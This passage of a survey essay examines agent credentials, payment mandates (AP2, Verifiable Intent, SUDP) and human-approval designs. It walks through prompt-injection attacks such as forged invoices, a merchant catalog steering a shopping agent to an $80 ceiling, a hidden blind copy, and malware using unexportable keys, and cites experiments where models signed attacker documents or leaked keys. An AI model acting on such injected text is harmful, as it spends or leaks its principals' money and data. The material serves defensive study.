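- AL3: the hardware also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime, so that a verifier can compare it with the expected version.

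A developer's laptop would typically reach AL2. This level assures the service that the key is in genuine hardware and cannot be exported, but gives it no information about the program requesting signatures.

*CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), a proposal for signing documents, points out that attestation ties a key to genuine hardware, not to a natural person. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's root of trust, so a compromise there would break the guarantee. An attacker's own laptop may contain a genuine security chip. In Ganesan's design, the manager's signature on the mandate distinguishes the company's key from the attacker's, so she has to be sure which key she is approving.

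### Exporting a key and using it in place

Secure hardware prevents an attacker from exporting a key, which would let them sign from anywhere, even after the original machine is switched off. By itself, it does little to stop an attacker from using the key in place, because it signs whatever an authorized program sends it. The attacker never learns the key but can still get the hardware to sign messages of their choice.

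SSH, a standard tool for logging in to remote servers, has had this problem for years. Its helper program holds keys and can accept signing requests from a remote machine. *Safer SSH agent forwarding* quotes the manual's warning that an attacker on that machine "cannot obtain key material" but can use the keys to log in elsewhere. According to OpenSSH's *SSH agent restriction*, attackers frequently exploit this. Users can set keys to expire or to require confirmation for each use, but few do, and attackers can often trick people into confirming.

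W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, ties a browser session to a private key so that stolen cookies stop working on other machines. W3C states under "Non-goals" that this doesn't stop an attacker who is on the user's device from using the session, since "the signing capability will likely still be available" to any program running as that user. W3C also makes no guarantee about which device holds the key or what state the device is in.

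Preventing export is still worth doing, because defenders have a better chance of finding malware that has to stay on the victim's machine. Google (2026), which employs the W3C draft's editors, says software alone can't reliably stop malware from stealing cookies on any operating system. The FIDO Alliance (2025), the industry group behind passkeys, calls this kind of theft "lift and shift" and presents DPoP and the W3C draft as responses to it.

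### How DPoP limits an attacker who controls the client

With DPoP, the signing has to happen on the victim's machine, but Fett and colleagues explain that hostile code in the client can produce proofs there and send them to the attacker's computer, which then makes the requests. A service that accepts only approved network addresses, as Okta did during the Drift thefts, would block those requests unless the attacker routed them through an approved address.

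The person who prepares proofs with future dates may be the client's legitimate user. In Fett and colleagues' example, a bank employee creates them on an office computer and uses them later on another machine, which bypasses the bank's audit controls. Each proof contains a hash of the access token, so proofs prepared for that token become useless when it expires. The attacker might use another prepared proof and a stolen refresh token to get a new access token, but couldn't have prepared proofs for the new token before it existed. A server can defeat prepared proofs by requiring each proof to include a fresh value that the server chooses, but this is optional in DPoP, and Ganesan doesn't say whether services should require it.

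The longest-lasting attack replaces the key. Hostile code in a browser app can quietly start a new authorization and tie the resulting tokens to a key the attacker owns. Those tokens work even when the client is offline. W3C warns of a similar attack by malware present when the browser registers a session. Ganesan's design defends against this better because the manager has to sign a mandate for each new key.

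For the invoice agent, an attacker's access would end at different times depending on what they had.

| What the attacker has | Where it works | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's key | Anywhere | The mandate expires or someone revokes the key |
| Code that can request signatures | Signing happens on the agent's machine, but requests may come from elsewhere | The code loses access to the authenticator, or the mandate expires or someone revokes it; tokens and proofs already issued may last slightly longer |
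| Prepared proofs and an access token | Anywhere | The token expires, or sooner if the service requires a fresh value |
| Their own key, enrolled as the agent's | Anywhere | The mandate expires or someone notices the key and revokes it |

Ending the attacker's access doesn't undo what they have already done. On a blockchain, for example, nobody can reverse a finalized transaction, as Algithami (2026) notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. A signature on a contract may also remain valid long after the attacker loses access.

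### Ganesan's four attackers

The content injector controls text that the agent reads, such as the forged invoice. This attacker can't make the model reveal a private key or long-lived token, because the model never receives one. The attacker also can't make the agent log in to a service where nobody has enrolled it, but can still get the forged $4,800 invoice paid if the mandate allows the payment without fresh approval. Ganesan acknowledges that permitted services can be misused this way and relies on narrow mandates to limit the damage.

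Co-resident code runs on the agent's machine with the same user privileges. It can't read the key, so it has to request signatures, and the authenticator refuses requests from any program outside the family of processes that the authenticator launched. This should stop unrelated malware on systems that can reliably trace where a process came from. However, Ganesan's example of this attacker is a compromised dependency's install script, which a coding agent may well run itself. The authenticator would then presumably sign for the script, because it would belong to the agent's family of processes.

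Malware could also start the agent and give it instructions. In the 2025 Nx attack, one of five incidents that Ganesan analyzes, malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines and used AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Ganesan expects that the authenticator would have blocked this attack because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal. That seems right about the theft, but similar malware might be able to tell an enrolled agent to make payments within its mandate. Any action that the mandate marks as high-risk would still need the manager's approval.

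The network and origin attacker runs servers that the agent might contact, and can record and resend the traffic it receives. A captured signature doesn't work at another service, because it names one service and contains a single-use challenge. This protection is the part of the design closest to ordinary passkeys and probably the strongest, but it depends on the harness reporting the correct address. Ganesan analyzes it against injected text and hostile servers, but not against malicious code that takes over the harness.

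The last attacker controls the software image of a cloud environment but not the hardware. The key service releases keys only to an environment with the expected measurement, so a modified image gets none. Cloud credentials also last for only one task. But if a malicious package was already in the image when the company recorded the expected measurement, the image would match and receive the keys.

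### What the exclusions leave open

Ganesan excludes four cases: an attacker with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine, physical attacks on secure hardware, a compromised identity provider, and a person who knowingly approves harmful actions. Ganesan promises to discuss the consequences but explains only the administrator case in any detail. An attacker with administrator privileges can defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature.

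The design suggests that an administrator couldn't copy the key but could replace the authenticator with a version that skips its own checks. The payment service would still enforce the mandate and require the manager's passkey for high-risk actions.

Ganesan also says that an administrator can't stop the authenticator without leaving a provable gap in its records. The authenticator signs a record of each action, links the records with hashes and regularly sends a signed signal to show that it is running. But the key for these records is in the same kind of hardware, so the administrator might be able to use it without copying it too. They could then keep the signal going and sign false records, unless the hardware restricts the key to the genuine authenticator, a restriction Ganesan doesn't specify.

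The identity provider is the company's login service, which can also set policy for its agents. Some services may leave policy checks to the provider, and a compromised provider could then approve requests that the mandate forbids. It couldn't simply forge an existing agent's signature, because services always check signatures themselves. But it could probably disable every agent, because the authenticator destroys an agent's keys when the provider reports revoking them.

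A successful physical attack could extract the key, leaving the company as exposed as if it had never used secure hardware. The exclusion for people covers only those who know the action is harmful, so it doesn't cover a tired manager who approves a forged invoice without reading it. Ganesan recognizes that frequent requests cause approval fatigue, but leaves it to future user studies.

### Experimental evidence on use in place

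Ganesan hasn't built a full authenticator and reports no experimental results. The paper's only evaluation is a judgment that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested a related design in which agents had a tool for signing documents with a key they couldn't read. They mostly used a software emulator of secure hardware, and they hid instructions in material that the agents read. With the key store but none of the other checks, three models signed a document of the attacker's choice in 18 of 108 trials. In a separate comparison, with the key in an ordinary file, the models revealed it in 8 of 36 trials. The hardware store prevents this because there is no key file to read.

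These results show that unexportable keys can still be misused, but probably understate what malicious code could do. Injected text works only if the model follows it, and a fourth model did so in only 1 of 48 trials. Malicious code in the runtime could call the key store directly.

With all of Sambrook and Sovio's checks in place, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The most important check requires the operator to register a hash of the intended document before the agent reads anything untrusted. The system then refuses to sign anything else. This works only if the document already exists, so if the agent has to write it, a person has to approve the signature.

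They also tried using a language model to judge whether each request matched the user's instructions. On its own, the judge blocked all 60 attempts to replace contract.txt with appendix_b.txt, but none of the 60 in which the substitute was named contract_v2_final_approved.txt. An attacker can easily choose a plausible name, so the judge provides little protection.

Sambrook and Sovio exclude kernel compromise and physical attacks, as Ganesan does. They also warn against using one hardware key for both the agent and the developer's ordinary SSH tools, because an agent that can run shell commands could then get signatures without going through any of the checks.

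Their measurements suggest roughly how much delay Ganesan's design might add. On a physical security chip, a signing request took about 350 milliseconds, even without the language-model judge. Ganesan's authenticator has to sign every call that uses a credential, so an agent that made 300 calls one after another could wait almost two minutes for signatures.

### SUDP: authorizing one operation

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, limits use in place by having the user authorize particular operations. Yu and colleagues define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service by holding a secret, or something derived from it that the service accepts. They want an untrusted agent to cause operations the user has authorized without ever gaining reusable authority. By their definition, an agent with a DPoP token and the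 means to prove possession still has reusable authority.

In SUDP, a separate custodian stores the payment service's credential in encrypted form. A payment would work as follows.

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, *o*, such as paying $3,200 to a particular account, once, before noon.
2. The custodian generates a random single-use value, *r*, and sends it to the finance manager's device along with the operation.
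3. The device displays the payment. If she approves, her passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values together and the label identifies the purpose of the signature. The same gesture produces a key that can unlock the custodian's store.
4. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it unlocks the credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

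Changing $3,200 to $4,800 would change H(*o*) and therefore β, so the signature would no longer match. A thief who copied the custodian's disk couldn't unlock the store without an enrolled passkey.

Yu and colleagues list seven security properties. The four core ones require that the user has authorized every operation, that the custodian performs exactly that operation, that it stays within the authorized time and number of uses, and that a compromised agent can't learn the secret. The other three protect secrets if an attacker steals the custodian's stored data, obtains keys from an earlier or later period, or reads the custodian's memory. SUDP has the first six properties under its assumptions. The seventh, protection against an attacker who reads the custodian's memory, requires the custodian to run in specialized hardware.

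For the authorization properties, they prove that an attacker's chance of success is at most

N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ

N is the number of enrolled passkeys, ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_cr is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The last term accounts for the chance that the custodian issues the same λ-bit random value twice in q requests. With 128-bit values, a billion requests would add only about 2⁻⁶⁸ to the attacker's chance of success.

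The proof assumes standard cryptography, a confidential connection from the manager's device to the custodian, and a custodian whose memory and records stay uncompromised while an authorization is valid. Its three assumptions about the surrounding system seem more likely to fail. The operation has to include every detail that affects what the payment service does, the manager's device has to display all of it accurately, and the agent must not be able to supply any such detail later. If the operation omitted the currency, the manager might approve 3,200 dollars and the agent might send 3,200 pounds.

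Asking the manager about every operation would be impractical for many agents, so SUDP also allows standing grants, which permit unlimited use until they expire. Yu and colleagues suggest these for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox, and for an agent's calls to its own language model. A compromised runtime could then trigger repeated calls without learning the secret, like an attacker who can request signatures from Ganesan's authenticator. Standing grants are also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent can't supply details later. If the manager approved any payment up to $5,000 for the rest of the day, the agent would still choose the payee and amount, and the proof wouldn't seem to cover those choices.

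In speed tests, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for a direct call. Yu and colleagues ran both on one machine with a software imitation of the passkey, so these figures exclude the time to read and approve a request. They didn't test the implementation against attacks on live agents, and they leave the burden of approvals in realistic work to future research.

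SUDP would be easier to adopt than Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, because the payment service can keep accepting its ordinary API key. Agent Authenticator needs either support from the service or a broker that obtains older kinds of token and keeps them from the model.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge three remaining limitations of SUDP. It carries out a harmful operation if the user approves an accurate description of it, so the forged invoice would still be paid if the manager believed it. A compromised passkey device can authorize anything. Malicious code inside the custodian can read secrets while it is processing a legitimate operation. Because the custodian decrypts its whole store to find the credential it needs, one approved $3,200 payment could expose every credential in the store. The attacker could then export them and use them from anywhere until the company replaced them.

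## Signed purchase instructions and the user's intent: the Agent Payments Protocol

Yu and colleagues' standing grants let an agent choose the payee and amount after the user has stopped watching. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with the same situation in online shopping, where a user approves limits and leaves, and the agent buys something within them. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added purchases in the user's absence, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance.

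AP2 calls a signed instruction a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may pay. Each can be open, meaning it contains limits, or closed, meaning it authorizes one exact purchase.

### Buying a pair of shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold sneakers. The purchase works like this.

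1. The user tells the shopping agent which shoes she wants. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair in women's size 9 from one named merchant, and an open payment mandate for at most $200 to that merchant. Both expire after an hour.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, displays the mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. They include the agent's public key, so a program without the matching private key can't use them.
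3. The user leaves. The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout with a price of $199.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so neither works for a different one.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the limits and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the checkout with the limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. If everything matches, the processor takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

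A user who stays until the end can approve the exact checkout herself, without any open mandates.

The merchant, credential provider and payment processor are all enforcement points. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires them to make these checks in deterministic code, even if they use language models for other work.

| Signature | What it proves, if the key is secret | What it leaves open |
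|---|---|---|
| On the open mandates | A trusted surface issued these limits | Whether the user understood them, and whether they match what she wanted |
| The merchant's, on the checkout | The merchant offered these shoes for $199 | Whether the offer is a good one |
| The agent's, on the closed mandates | Something with access to the agent's key chose this checkout | Why it chose this checkout |
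| On the receipts | The merchant and the processor reported this outcome | Whether the user is happy with it |

In the sample, the key that signed the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider, not to the user. AP2 allows this if the merchant and the payment companies trust the provider to obtain the user's consent. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. Such a key resembles an issuer key, because whoever holds it can probably create mandates in the name of any of the provider's users. AP2 also lets users sign with their own credentials, which a separate issuer vouches for.

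### How AP2 limits a deceived agent

AP2's security section assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If injected text causes the agent to make a bad purchase, the section relies on the limits to keep the worst case "strictly bounded". In the sneaker example, the worst case should be $200 spent on the right shoes at the named merchant.

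That bound is weaker if the agent signs twice. The $200 maximum applies to each payment, so an agent that bought two pairs under the same open mandates could spend $398. AP2 forbids this, but the rule is addressed to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model that the documentation also calls a potential attacker. Credential providers and payment processors may reject the second purchase but don't have to. The documentation suggests putting ordinary code between the model and the signing key. This would stop a deceived model from signing again, but probably not malicious code that can use the key directly.

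The bound also depends on who writes the limits. The agent drafts them after working out what the user wants, and AP2 leaves that step out of scope, as Kasselman and colleagues do with missions. Unless the deployment adds another check, only the user's review prevents a deceived agent from writing itself generous limits.

AP2's introduction offers "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user" as the way for a merchant to be sure that a request reflects "the user's true intent". The security section supports only a narrower claim, that the purchase stayed within limits that somebody signed.

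### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a related standard called Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026) introduced it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* by asking how people can know that an agent is "doing exactly what we asked". Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that companies would use AP2 to communicate a user's authorization and Verifiable Intent to prove it to one another.

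The draft of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) has three layers for purchases in the user's absence.

| Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | The user's identity, the last digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| User's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent | The final checkout and payment | About 5 minutes |

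Each layer names the key that must sign the next one. If the user says, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse," verifiers can reject a $310 checkout, a different store or an expired mandate. But the draft treats brand, color and size as information only, so a racket in the wrong color might pass every check. An individual draft on the IETF's site notes that the limits also don't cover outside conditions, such as whether a venue is open, and proposes a way to add them.

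Mastercard says the problem is that nobody can verify that an agent's actions "actually reflect the user's wishes". It describes the solution as evidence that those actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user". That description is accurate, but an action can be within scope without reflecting the user's wishes. A $300 limit at a sports shop permits thousands of different purchases, and the user would be happy with only some of them.

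### Attacks before anyone signs

The most detailed study of this gap is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Intuit. It catalogs 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and sorts them into five families according to which part of the protocol fails first.

| Family | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | Text in a product catalog persuades the agent to request a higher limit |
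| Authority spoofing | 9 | Malware copies a signing key |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 13 | The agent connects to an impostor's server |
| State binding | 9 | An attacker reuses an old mandate |
| Accountability | 7 | A marketplace's name hides the actual seller |

Eight threats scored "High" in at least one of the five ways considered for deploying AP2. None of the eight is the theft of a signing key or the compromise of an agent's runtime, but this doesn't mean those attacks are less dangerous. The score averages a conventional severity rating with a rating for how much the attack involves features such as autonomy and tool use. For example, reusing a mandate had a higher conventional rating than poisoning the agent's context (8.9 against 8.3) but a lower overall score (at most 6.7 against 7.2).

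Aviv and colleagues built five demonstrations that together cover the eight threats. In the most relevant one, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50, and a malicious merchant wants $80.

1. The shopping agent has a helper model that compares proposed mandates with the user's request. An update to its prompt has made it less strict, so it now accepts differences that the context seems to justify.
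2. The merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copies the range into the open payment mandate and leaves out any restriction on payees.
4. The helper model accepts the merchant's explanation and gives no warning.
5. The trusted surface shows the user a $50 camera with an $80 ceiling for headroom. She relies on the explanation and the lack of a warning, and approves.
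6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

Every signature is valid, and $80 is within the limit. The attacker didn't need a key, because the deception happened before the agent produced anything for AP2 to protect.

The attack needs several things to go wrong, including a loosened prompt and a user who approves a limit $30 above the one she asked for. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction and reject any maximum above the user's limit. These measures should work if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit directly from the user, but if the agent supplies it, the attacker may be able to change it too.

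Another demonstration uses a weakness in AP2's reference code. A thief with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent and has it state, in an unsigned field for risk information, that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The payment companies then skip the real check. The fix is to accept risk information only if an authorized source has signed it. The remaining demonstrations exploit look-alike tools, a payment platform that mixes up its customers' records, and a look-alike address that makes the agent fall back to an older version of AP2.

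No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so Aviv and colleagues attacked a test system they built. They report no success rates, so their demonstrations show that these attacks can work in a deployment with the necessary weaknesses, but not how often the attacks would succeed against a current model. Aviv and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which prompt injection manipulated an AP2 shopping agent's product rankings and leaked user data, despite the signed mandates.

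Eight outside raters chose the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the scoring method is fairly consistent, though consistent ratings can still be wrong. A general-purpose threat-modeling tool found 32 of the catalog's 48 threats at least in part, and it found no threats that the catalog lacked. The tool missed four of the ten semantic threats.

The researchers' scanner for these threats in AP2 software had mixed results. It found all six threats in a test system where agents and merchants shared tools, but only three of five in a system with several cooperating agents. It missed context poisoning in all five runs of the second system. The scanner's live-attack layer did not detect context poisoning in any system, so a clean scan isn't evidence that an agent can resist a persuasive catalog.

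### One request in two worlds

In the camera attack, a stricter check could have caught the mismatch between $50 and $80. Sometimes there is no mismatch to catch.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a $4,200 invoice from a genuine supplier. In the first case, the company's owner wants it paid. In the second, she wants it held because half the goods arrived broken, but a forged message tells the agent that the supplier has replaced them. The agent asks to pay in both cases, and the gateway has the same request, credentials, policy and running total for the day.

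Let *x* be everything the gateway checks, and let *a* be the probability that it allows the payment given *x*. Since *x* is the same in both worlds, *a* is too. The chance of a mistake is 1 − *a* in the world where she wants to pay and *a* in the world where she doesn't, and

(1 − *a*) + *a* = 1

A gateway that always allows the payment is wrong in the second world, one that always refuses it is wrong in the first, and one that chooses at random only divides the errors between the two worlds. Stronger signatures don't help, because they are part of *x* and valid in both worlds.

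Authorization therefore doesn't verify the owner's intent. The gateway can apply her policy correctly in both worlds and still do something she doesn't want in one of them.

### Giving the gateway more information

The argument is valid, but it assumes that *x* is identical in the two worlds. Designers can often give the gateway something that differs.

| Extra information | When it separates the worlds | When they look the same again |
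|---|---|---|
| A hold on the invoice in the accounting system | The owner sets the hold and the agent can't remove it | She hasn't set it yet |
| The source of the message that prompted the payment | The gateway can tell that the sender is an impostor | The attacker sends the message from a genuine account |
| A signed mandate for each invoice | She signs only for invoices she wants paid | She changes her mind after signing |
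| A delivery record | The warehouse reports the broken goods | Nobody has opened the boxes |

Surapani and colleagues provide a general way to use a message's source. They keep one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and the enforcement point checks both. A payment would need authority from the owner and a reason from a source entitled to give one. This is a promising way to stop confused deputies, but an invoice agent can't ignore outsiders' messages, so somebody must decide which facts a supplier's email may establish.

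Structured limits like AP2's reduce the number of unwanted payments that can pass, though they don't reveal what the owner wants. A mandate for one invoice gives an attacker far fewer possible payments to exploit than permission to pay any invoice up to $5,000.

A human bookkeeper would make the same mistake if the owner had told nobody about the hold. The argument applies to anyone who has to decide using only *x*, and doesn't depend on machines or cryptography. But a bookkeeper often has other information and can ask when unsure.

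Another objection is that the owner's private wishes shouldn't count. If she signed a policy that allows the payment, the supplier and the bank should be able to rely on it. This seems right as a rule about who bears the loss. But the system is then enforcing the signed policy, so its designers shouldn't promise that it enforces her wishes.

Designers should say which record represents the owner's wishes and who can change it. If that record is the hold in the accounting system, they can protect the hold and state that stopping payments the owner forgot to put on hold is a non-goal for the gateway.

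### Estimating intent

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that no system can verify intent. Whether a payment followed a rule, such as a budget limit, has a definite answer that anyone can confirm afterward. Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe the user's state of mind, even after the payment. A user who doesn't complain may just be tolerating the result.

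They therefore consider the name "Verifiable Intent" misleading, although they think the cryptography is sound and accept that the standard isn't presented as a way to enforce open-ended instructions. They worry that auditors, regulators and users will take the name literally. This worry seems reasonable, since Kaushik writes that the standard turns intent into "an explicit, cryptographically verifiable artifact".

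Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report two separate results, a definite yes or no on whether the action follows the rules and an explicitly uncertain estimate of whether the user wanted it. They say the SentinelAgent system's designers also concluded that they could check intent only probabilistically.

The best argument for using estimates is that every gateway already relies on one. Let *q* be the probability that the owner wants the invoice held, *L* the loss if the company pays it anyway, and *D* the cost of holding it when she wanted it paid. To minimize the expected loss, the gateway should pay only if

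*q* < *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If a wrong payment loses the full $4,200 and a needless delay costs $50, the cutoff is about 1.2%. A gateway that pays everything under $5,000 acts as if *q* were always below the cutoff. If the company states its estimate of *q* explicitly, it can check whether that assumption is plausible.

An estimate can improve decisions without being certain. Suppose the owner would want to hold one invoice in 500. Then *q* is 0.2%, and the gateway should pay. If the agent acted on a message with a feature 20 times as common before unwanted payments as before wanted ones, *q* rises to about 3.9%, and the gateway should hold the invoice and ask her. But if the forged message looks exactly like a genuine one, the estimate stays at 0.2%. The two-worlds argument applies to an estimator too, because its output depends only on its inputs.

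Refusing an action can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment and then deals with the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. In the formula, *D* is large because the agent has already spent money that is lost if the process stops. Bhatia and Neuman would set the cutoff mainly by how reversible an action is. This makes sense for payments, because *L* is much smaller for a transfer that the company can recall.

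They also point out three difficulties with estimates:

- Designers have no true record of intent against which to tune the cutoff. User feedback partly measures how much people will put up with.
- A very cautious cutoff produces so many questions that people start to approve them automatically.
- An estimate loses most of its meaning when it passes to another company. The recipient can't check a bare score without the conversation behind it, and sharing the conversation may expose private information. Bhatia and Neuman think a bare score is worse than none if the recipient simply trusts it.

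The first difficulty is real but probably overstated for invoices. The owner can usually say whether she wanted a payment, and a few hundred answers would show whether high scores match the payments she wanted. Attackers are a more serious problem, because they can choose messages that score well. Sambrook and Sovio's language-model judge, for example, missed every substituted document with a plausible file name. A company could reasonably use an estimate to hold payments that the rules would allow, but it shouldn't use a high score to permit a payment that the rules forbid.

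### Permissions tied to a task

Some designers try to put the user's intent into the credential. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), an Internet-Draft, defines an "intent token" that an authorization server issues to carry "user-authorized intent". The draft also gives each agent a checksum, a hash of its system prompt, tools and model settings. *Agentic JWT* (2025) reports that a prototype blocked out-of-scope requests, replayed requests, impersonation and some routes for prompt injection, and added less than a millisecond of delay.

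Tokens like these are useful even though they can't establish what the user wants. A token for summarizing invoices, for example, doesn't permit paying them. If the checksum covers the helper model, it could reveal a change to the agent's instructions, such as the loosened prompt in the camera attack. A forged email wouldn't change the checksum, because emails aren't part of the agent's configuration. And if the task is to pay invoices, the token permits the $4,200 payment in both worlds.

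### What a signature proves in a dispute

AP2's mandates are also meant to settle disputes after a purchase. The specification describes the mandates and receipts together as a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", meaning that the participants can't credibly deny their part in it. The strength of that claim depends on what someone is trying to deny.

Suppose the camera buyer disputes the $80 charge. If she signed the open mandates with her own key, the signature is good evidence that her key was used to approve an $80 ceiling. Aviv and colleagues warn that malware may have used the key, so the signature doesn't establish that she approved anything. They also describe an attack in which a hijacked screen shows her a harmless request and her approval is used to sign a different mandate. To rule out both attacks, an investigator needs evidence that the key was secure and that the trusted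 surface displayed the mandate accurately.

Even with that evidence, she can truthfully say that she misunderstood what "headroom" meant and never wanted to pay $80. She can also say that she never saw the final checkout, because the agent signed it after she had left. Both statements are consistent with all the signatures.

The mandates could even make her position worse. They record the $80 ceiling but not the catalog text that made it seem normal, so a bank that looked only at the signed evidence would probably side with the merchant. Aviv and colleagues recommend also tying the relevant context to the mandate. An investigator could then read the merchant's claim about headroom next to her original request for a camera for $50 or less. This wouldn't prove what she wanted, but it would give the bank a good reason to believe her.

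## Asking a person to approve: what a confirmation proves

The camera buyer approved an $80 ceiling because the screen repeated the attacker's explanation for it. Any agent that writes its own requests for approval has a similar weakness. Such requests are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on approval while the agent is working.

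Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. They assume a fully hostile agent that chooses every tool call and every word of explanation, and can flood the approver with requests or replay old approvals. They also assume that the approver is honest but may be inattentive.

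### Effect binding and trusted rendering

Effect binding means that an approval covers one exact action. European payment rules similarly require that the code a payer enters work only for the amount and payee the payer saw. In Agent Step-Up (ASU), a design by Kodathala and colleagues, a $3,200 invoice payment would work like this.

1. The agent sends the call to a gateway on another machine. The gateway turns it into a standard record of the tool, every argument, the user, the session and an expiry time, and computes the record's hash, *h*.
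2. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the record and shows the finance manager a card on her phone. The card doesn't pass through the agent.
3. She approves, and her passkey signs *c* = H(label, *h*, approval ID, random value, *g*), where H is a hash function and *g* is the hash of any standing permission she grants at the same time.
4. The gateway marks the approval as used and pays according to the stored record. If the agent resubmits the call with $4,800, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses.

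Yu and colleagues' SUDP binds approvals in much the same way, and Kodathala and colleagues don't claim that binding is new. They focus on attacks, many of which target the card.

In trusted rendering, trusted code rather than the agent writes the description the person relies on. The code produces this card from the same record that the gateway will execute, and two different actions must never produce the same card. ASU's card lists every recipient in its title and replaces runs of invisible characters with a visible marker. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.

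In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's own description leaves out the blind copy but is otherwise accurate. Kodathala and colleagues showed that description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all of them approved, but all refused when they saw the trusted card, which named both recipients.

Current software often lacks one or both protections. Kodathala and colleagues tested the form prompts that tool servers can send through the Model Context Protocol. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. They also audited ten agent runtimes. In four of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, the action could still change after approval.

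### What each design lacks

Kodathala and colleagues ran the competing designs on the same gateway, so that each differed from ASU mainly in the protection it left out.

| Design | What the person does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A yes in the chat | Answers in the agent's own channel | Independence from the agent, which can write the question and may be able to supply the answer |
| A card worded by the agent | Approves on a separate device; the gateway still binds the call | Trusted rendering |
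| Approval of a whole session | Approves with a passkey, but not for any particular call | Effect binding and single use |
| A one-time code | Supplies a code that works for any call | Effect binding and a record that outsiders can verify |
| A card with only payee and amount | Signs without seeing the other arguments | Part of trusted rendering |
| A confirmation on the agent's host | Reads a trusted card, without a second device or a signature | Independence if an attacker controls the host, and a record that outsiders can verify |
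| ASU | Reads a trusted card on a phone and signs with a passkey | None of these |

### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 trials of 28 scripted attack variants. They also replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected attack from AgentDojo. The approvers were short programs. One compared the whole card with the card the task should have produced. Another read only the main fields and missed differences at fixed rates, such as 20% for a changed name in an email address. A third approved 30% of requests without reading them, and a fourth accepted whatever the agent wrote as true.

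Binding worked as expected. When the approver had approved a whole session, the agent succeeded every time it tried to change the arguments, reuse an old approval or redirect a standing permission. Under ASU, with the approver that read only the main fields, none of these attempts succeeded. This result follows almost directly from the designs, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge.

Trusted rendering depended much more on the approver. In AgentDojo, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against a card worded by the agent and 3% against ASU, if the approver compared the whole card. If the approver believed the agent's explanation, ASU's rate was also 54%. Removing the explanation reduced that rate to 5%. Designers should probably leave the explanation out, since removing it barely changed the language models'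 decisions in a separate test.

Using a phone for confirmation made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own host performed the same as ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed because ASU offered an "allow similar" option. None of the experiments compromised the host's display, so they couldn't show any benefit from moving the card to a phone. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) likewise reduced attack success to 0% with a trusted card in the browser's own interface, but it also assumed a trusted host and used a simulated approver. The argument for a phone is that malware on the agent's host can't reach it, and that the passkey leaves a signature others can check.

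When the agent tried to redirect a standing permission to a new recipient, the "Allow similar" option reduced the share of attacks let through from 20% to 0% for the approver that read the main fields. For the careless approver, the option raised that share from 30% to 70%, because one tap also approved later actions.

The overhead was low in these tests. All 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks finished, averaging 0.75 approval requests per task, and the gateway added only a few milliseconds to each step. That delay doesn't include the time a person needs to read a request and decide.

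### Language models as approvers

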